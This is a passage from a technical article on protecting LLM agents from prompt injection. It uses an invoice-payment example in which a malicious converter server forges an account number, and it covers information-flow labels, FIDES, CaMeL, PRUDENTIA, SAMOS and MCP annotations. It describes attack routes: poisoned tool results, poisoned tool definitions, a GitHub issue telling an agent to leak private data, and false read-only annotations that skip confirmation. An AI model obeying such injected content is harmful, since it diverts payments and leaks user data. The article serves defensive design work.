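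Metere acknowledges a similar limit, which is that an admitted server can still misbehave through the tools the company has allowed. A signature also doesn't guarantee that everything in the register's own answers is true, because the register will sign a supplier's false note along with the rest of the record.

Signatures therefore help the company most when the attacker sits between the host and an honest server. They help little against the converter's own operator, who can sign any text, but they still give the host a reliable record that 9082 came from the converter. The host can use that record to stop the payment even if the model treats the forgery as genuine.

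## Enforcing origin labels outside the model

The host has a record that the number ending in 9082 came from the converter, but that record protects the company only if ordinary code checks it before the payment tool runs. The standard method for such checks is information-flow control, which attaches a label to every piece of data, updates the labels as a program combines the data, and compares them with a policy before each consequential action. Wang and colleagues trace the method to work by Denning in 1976 and describe several recent systems that apply it to agents.

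The two kinds of labels are confidentiality labels, which record who may read a piece of data, and integrity labels, which record the trust level of its least trusted source. Agent researchers often use both because attackers often use injected commands to try to leak secrets. The invoice agent mainly needs integrity labels because the attacker wants to change a number rather than read one.

### Two rules

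The host starts by giving each tool result the level that the company has set for its connection. With two levels, the user's request, the company's instructions and the register's answers are high, and the converter's results are low. The first rule covers anything made from other data:

*L*(*z*) = min(*L*(*x*₁), …, *L*(*x*ₙ))

Here *L* is the label and *z* is any value derived from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. A single low input makes the result low. The second rule covers actions:

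allow *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) only if *L*(*aᵢ*) ≥ *R*(*f*, *i*) for every *i*

In this rule, *f* is a tool, *aᵢ* is one of its arguments, and *R*(*f*, *i*) is the level the company requires for that argument. The decision to call the tool can count as another argument, labelled according to everything the model had read by then.

For the payment tool, the company would require a high label on the account number and accept a low one on the total, which only the invoice can supply. A false total of €9,100 would therefore pass, and the user would have to catch it in the approval dialog.

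*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reverses the scale, so untrusted data has the higher label and a combination takes the highest label among its inputs. The effect is the same. The paper also describes labels that list everyone who might have written a value, and a combination's label then includes all the names from its inputs. This may suit the company better than two levels, because it could then require that an account number's label list only the user and the register.

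### The payment with one label and with many

The simplest design keeps one origin label for the whole context, and everything the model writes inherits it. A more elaborate design labels each value separately and keeps values from less trusted sources where the model can't read them.

| Step | One label for the context | A label on each value |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to pay the supplier | The context is high | The context is high |
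| The converter returns the invoice text | The context falls to low | The host stores the text as a low value, and the context stays high |
| The register returns 4417 | The answer is high, but the context stays low | The answer is high |
| The model tries to pay 4417 | Blocked | Allowed |
| The model tries to pay 9082 | Blocked | Blocked |

With one label, both the attack and the honest payment fail. Even if the model copied 4417 faithfully from the register, the host can't confirm that from the model's output, so it has to assume that the converter's text influenced everything the model wrote afterwards.

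With separate labels, the legitimate payment passes because the account number doesn't depend on anything from the converter. This works only if the user named the supplier. If the name came from the invoice, the register's answer would be low as well under Costa and colleagues' rule, because a tool's result also inherits the labels of its arguments. This strictness guards against a malicious converter, which could report the name of a supplier that the attacker owns. The register would then correctly return that supplier's account.

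The company could have the user confirm the supplier's name, which is easier to check than an account number. Or it could make an exception and treat every account number from the register as high. The converter could then redirect a payment to another registered supplier, but not to an account that isn't in the register.

### Why imitation can't raise a label

The host sets the first label from the connection, and after that a combination can never have a higher label than its lowest-labeled input. Neither formula depends on what a text looks like, so a perfect copy of a register record has the same low label as the rest of the converter's result.

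The value's label also stays low whether or not the forgery fools the model. If the model passes the stored value to the payment tool, the value keeps its low label. If the model instead opens the converter's text and then types 9082 itself, opening the text has already lowered the context's label, so everything the model types afterward is also labeled low. Host-written markers, by contrast, work only if the model applies them.

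### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, puts separate labels into practice with two models. One plans the work and calls the tools. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Simon Willison had proposed this division in 2023. For the invoice, it would go like this:

1. The planning model calls the converter. The result has a lower level of trust than the context, so the host stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
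2. The planning model asks the second model to find the total in that variable. The answer goes into another variable, also with a low label.
3. The planning model calls the register with the supplier's name from the user's request. The answer is high, so the planning model can read it.
4. The planning model calls the payment tool with the number ending in 4417 and the name of the variable that holds the total. The host fills in the total, checks the labels and forwards the call.

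The forged record may well fool the second model, but anything that model returns still has a low label. The planning model can also open a variable and read its contents, which lowers the context's label for the rest of the job.

Some tasks depend on a small fact from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. The label then records how much information the answer can carry, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text.

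CaMeL, also from 2025, restricts the planning model further. Its plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent may inspect a variable and change its plan (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of its data. This is similar to having a model write code to pass results between tools, with labels and a policy added. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a purpose-built language with simpler control flow, because Python's exceptions and flexible types make it hard to prove where data can flow.

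Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, whose tasks include banking and email. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an agent with no defence. FIDES without its policy checks allowed 21 successes, since nothing stopped the planning model from opening variables and acting on them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the simple agent with one label for its context.

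Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks still succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed and reclassified them. One reason they gave for such corrections was that some attacks altered only a text and not the agent's actions, though a company might not regard all of those attacks as harmless.

The labels in this test were also better than an operator could expect, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The zero shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator has to choose labels without knowing which attacks are coming.

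### Tool definitions as a way in

The test also left out the invoice attacker's most useful advantage, which is control over the tool definition. FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the tools are trustworthy and only the data they fetch may be hostile. If a converter is malicious, the host can still label all of its results low. Its definition is harder to handle because the planning model reads it before doing anything.

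The formal model behind FIDES allows tool definitions to carry a label, but the planners in the paper set that label to fully trusted. If the description of `convert_document` included the claim that the supplier's account ends in 9082, the planning model could copy the number into the payment call. The host would treat the number as high integrity because the context had never been labeled low.

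Labelling the description low would close this gap, but it would also lower the context's label from the start and block the payment. The company can instead write its own description of the converter's tool, or have someone review the converter's description and pin it. The protection then depends on this writing or review, which these systems presuppose.

### The cost in completed tasks

Enforcement also blocks honest work. Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks a GPT-4o agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

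| AgentDojo tasks | No policy checks | Checks with one context label | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the agent with one context label, but it did worse on travel tasks. The policy allows many of the travel tools to run in a low context, so the single label blocked little, while FIDES lost tasks because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. Using the reasoning model o1 raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

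A newer model than GPT-4o or o1 wouldn't recover all of the loss. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the agent has to read the data before it can choose its next action, for instance when the user tells it to follow the instructions in a file. The policy is meant to block most of these tasks if the data is untrusted. Even a perfect model could complete only about 56% of the tasks without relying on such data, and FIDES with GPT-4o was already close to this. The invoice payment is the easier kind of task, because the agent makes the same calls whatever the invoice contains.

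Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons make enforcement look worse than it is. A cautious company wouldn't let an undefended agent send money without asking, so the fair comparison is with an agent that requests approval before every consequential action. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed with no approvals at all, using o3-mini:

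| Design | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| One context label | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES without changing its label checks. It tells the planning model which labels and policies apply, so the model can look for a way to proceed that needs no approval. The model must also write a plan before it opens a variable.

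PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which raises the text's label to high. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten small tasks. If the agent read the email without endorsement, its context's label would become low and the user would have to approve each of the ten actions, whereas endorsing the email takes one approval.

When Kolluri and colleagues allowed unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA had less of an advantage. With o4-mini, it completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES completed 75.7%. PRUDENTIA still needed about half as many approvals (a total of 19.2, against 36.8 for FIDES). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, 14.6–61.1% of attacks diverted an unprotected agent. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which never had to ask for approval. But WASP's only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to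 read what strangers wrote.

Other researchers try to recover lost tasks by estimating which inputs influenced an answer. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a system called RTBAS does this using the model's attention patterns and a second model as a judge. This could let imitation work again, because the judge might attribute 9082 to the register. A method that Costa and colleagues mention seems safer. It selects the messages that mattered and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the omitted text can't directly influence the new answer.

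### SAMOS and enforcement at a gateway

FIDES and CaMeL change how the agent works, which isn't possible with a closed host such as Claude Desktop. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a system that puts the checks in a gateway between the host and its servers. SAMOS needs no change to the planning model. The user only has to replace the servers in the host's settings with the gateway.

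SAMOS labels tools instead of individual values. A developer or administrator marks each tool as high or low in confidentiality, once for what it reads and once for where it writes. Further annotations can limit a tool's access to the network, files or other programs. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session and updates it after every call.

Ntousakis tested SAMOS on a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts an issue in a public repository with instructions for the agent to collect personal details from the owner's private repositories and publish them. When the agent reads the issue, SAMOS marks the session as public, and the gateway then refuses access to private repositories.

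The thesis reports only this case and gives no figures for completed tasks. A legitimate job that needs both a public issue and a private file would presumably fail too, and Ntousakis suggests running such jobs in a separate session with another agent. If one tool can read both public and private repositories, a fixed label on the tool will be wrong for one of the two kinds. The developer then has to split the tool in two or have it report the confidentiality of each file.

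SAMOS wouldn't stop the wrong payment, because its design assumes that tools are honest and its labels cover secrecy, not who may decide an account number. If each tool also had an integrity label, the gateway would block the honest payment along with the forged one, as it would with a single label, because it can observe calls and results but not which of them the model relied on.

A gateway could use a narrower check for values as distinctive as account numbers. It could record the account numbers that the register returns during the job and reject payments to any other account. This works even after the model has read the forgery, because the converter can't add a number to the register's answers. The gateway would have to take numbers only from the register's checked account field, not from the notes.

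The gateway also has to identify which calls belong to the same job, or it might apply one job's label to another. SAMOS starts a session whenever a client connects to a server, but Model Context Protocol has since dropped its sessions. Applications may still keep their own state, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, so the host could attach a job number to each call.

### Annotations from the servers

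The host can label a result by its connection, but only the register's developers know that staff check the account field and suppliers write the notes. The developers could pass on this knowledge through tool annotations. MCP has had five annotations since March 2025. One is a display title, and the others are hints about whether a tool only reads data, might destroy something, can safely run twice, or deals with the outside world.

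Of these hints, `openWorldHint` comes closest to an integrity label, because it marks tools that may interact with outside content, which may be hostile. If a server omits a hint, the host should assume the least safe value. Model Context Protocol found that hosts vary in how strictly they do this.

According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), Visual Studio Code's Copilot asks for confirmation before running a tool unless the tool is marked as read-only. A server could therefore avoid the confirmation dialog by falsely marking a destructive tool as read-only.

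SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would extend annotations from tools to the data they return. Writing as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, Morrow listed five fields for results:

- `sensitiveHint` and `privateHint` mark data that needs protection.
- `openWorldHint` marks content from outside.
- `maliciousActivityHint` warns of a suspected attack.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

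Requests could also carry annotations, and so could each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits. The register could then mark a supplier's note as outside content and leave the account field unmarked.

Under the rules Dumbris describes for spreading annotations, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, a yes-or-no hint stays at yes once any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. After the agent has called the converter and the register, the session would be marked as containing outside content, with both servers among its sources. These marks wouldn't show which server supplied the account number. A host that relied on them would have to block or query the honest payment, as it would with any single label.

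The converter could also leave `openWorldHint` off or name the register in `attribution`. Spahr-Summers raised this problem when the maintainers first discussed annotations. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the original proposal, went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

According to Model Context Protocol, annotations become useful once the operator knows the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base policy on their annotations, while a stranger's annotations are "informational at best". The invoice agent's host could accept the register's marks on its own fields and discard the converter's claims. It seems to me, though, that the host should discard only claims that would raise a label. A warning from the converter that lowers a label is safe to accept, because at worst it blocks a payment.

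Even a vetted server's annotations don't enforce anything by themselves. Model Context Protocol separates hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which must be true for the system to be safe. It recommends leaving contracts to authorization, the transport or the runtime. The host's code would still have to apply the two rules, using the register's annotations as one source of labels.

SEP-1913 isn't part of the protocol yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists it as a draft and leaves open whether results should carry annotations at all. The group behind the charter can only make recommendations. kapil8811 submitted reference code in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, with modules for policies and for propagating annotations, but the request to merge it was still open in April 2026.

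### Where enforcement breaks

Both rules assume the first label is correct. If a host treats every installed server as trusted, the converter's results get a high label and the forged number passes every check. The same happens if the host gives one high label to a gateway that has both the register and the converter behind it. Labels also have to stay attached to data when it is stored. An agent that saves 9082 to memory without its low label may later read it back as its own trusted note.

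Exceptions are another weak point because they deliberately raise labels. Suppose the agent asks the user to endorse the converted invoice. The user sees the right supplier, the right total and an official-looking register record, and agrees, which gives the forged number a high label. It would be safer to ask the user to endorse only the supplier's name and the total, and to show where each came from. Kolluri and colleagues recommend displaying labels and origins in such requests but leave the design to future work. They also warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

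A yes-or-no exception can be just as harmful if the company chooses the wrong question. If the question is whether the supplier's account has passed verification, the converter can get a false answer accepted, even though a single bit is too small to hold an account number or a command.

Labeling a whole result fails when a trusted store contains text from outsiders, because a supplier's note arrives with the register's high label. FIDES can label each field separately, which solves this if someone has marked the notes as low. If the agent can also update the register, it might write the converter's number into a supplier's record and later read it back as high, so the company has to restrict updates to the register as strictly as payments.

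A high label also doesn't guarantee that a value is correct. If the planning model confuses two suppliers and pays the wrong one's genuine account, the payment passes because the account number came from the register. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their guarantees, which is a reason to keep some human approval for large payments even when an attack is unlikely.

Finally, a false answer may cause harm without ever reaching a restricted tool. If a user asks only which account a supplier uses, the agent might read the forged record and reply with 9082, and the user might then pay that account through the bank's website. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, although their design also allows a check on replies. The host could withhold an account number with a low label from the reply, or show it with a note that it came from the converter.
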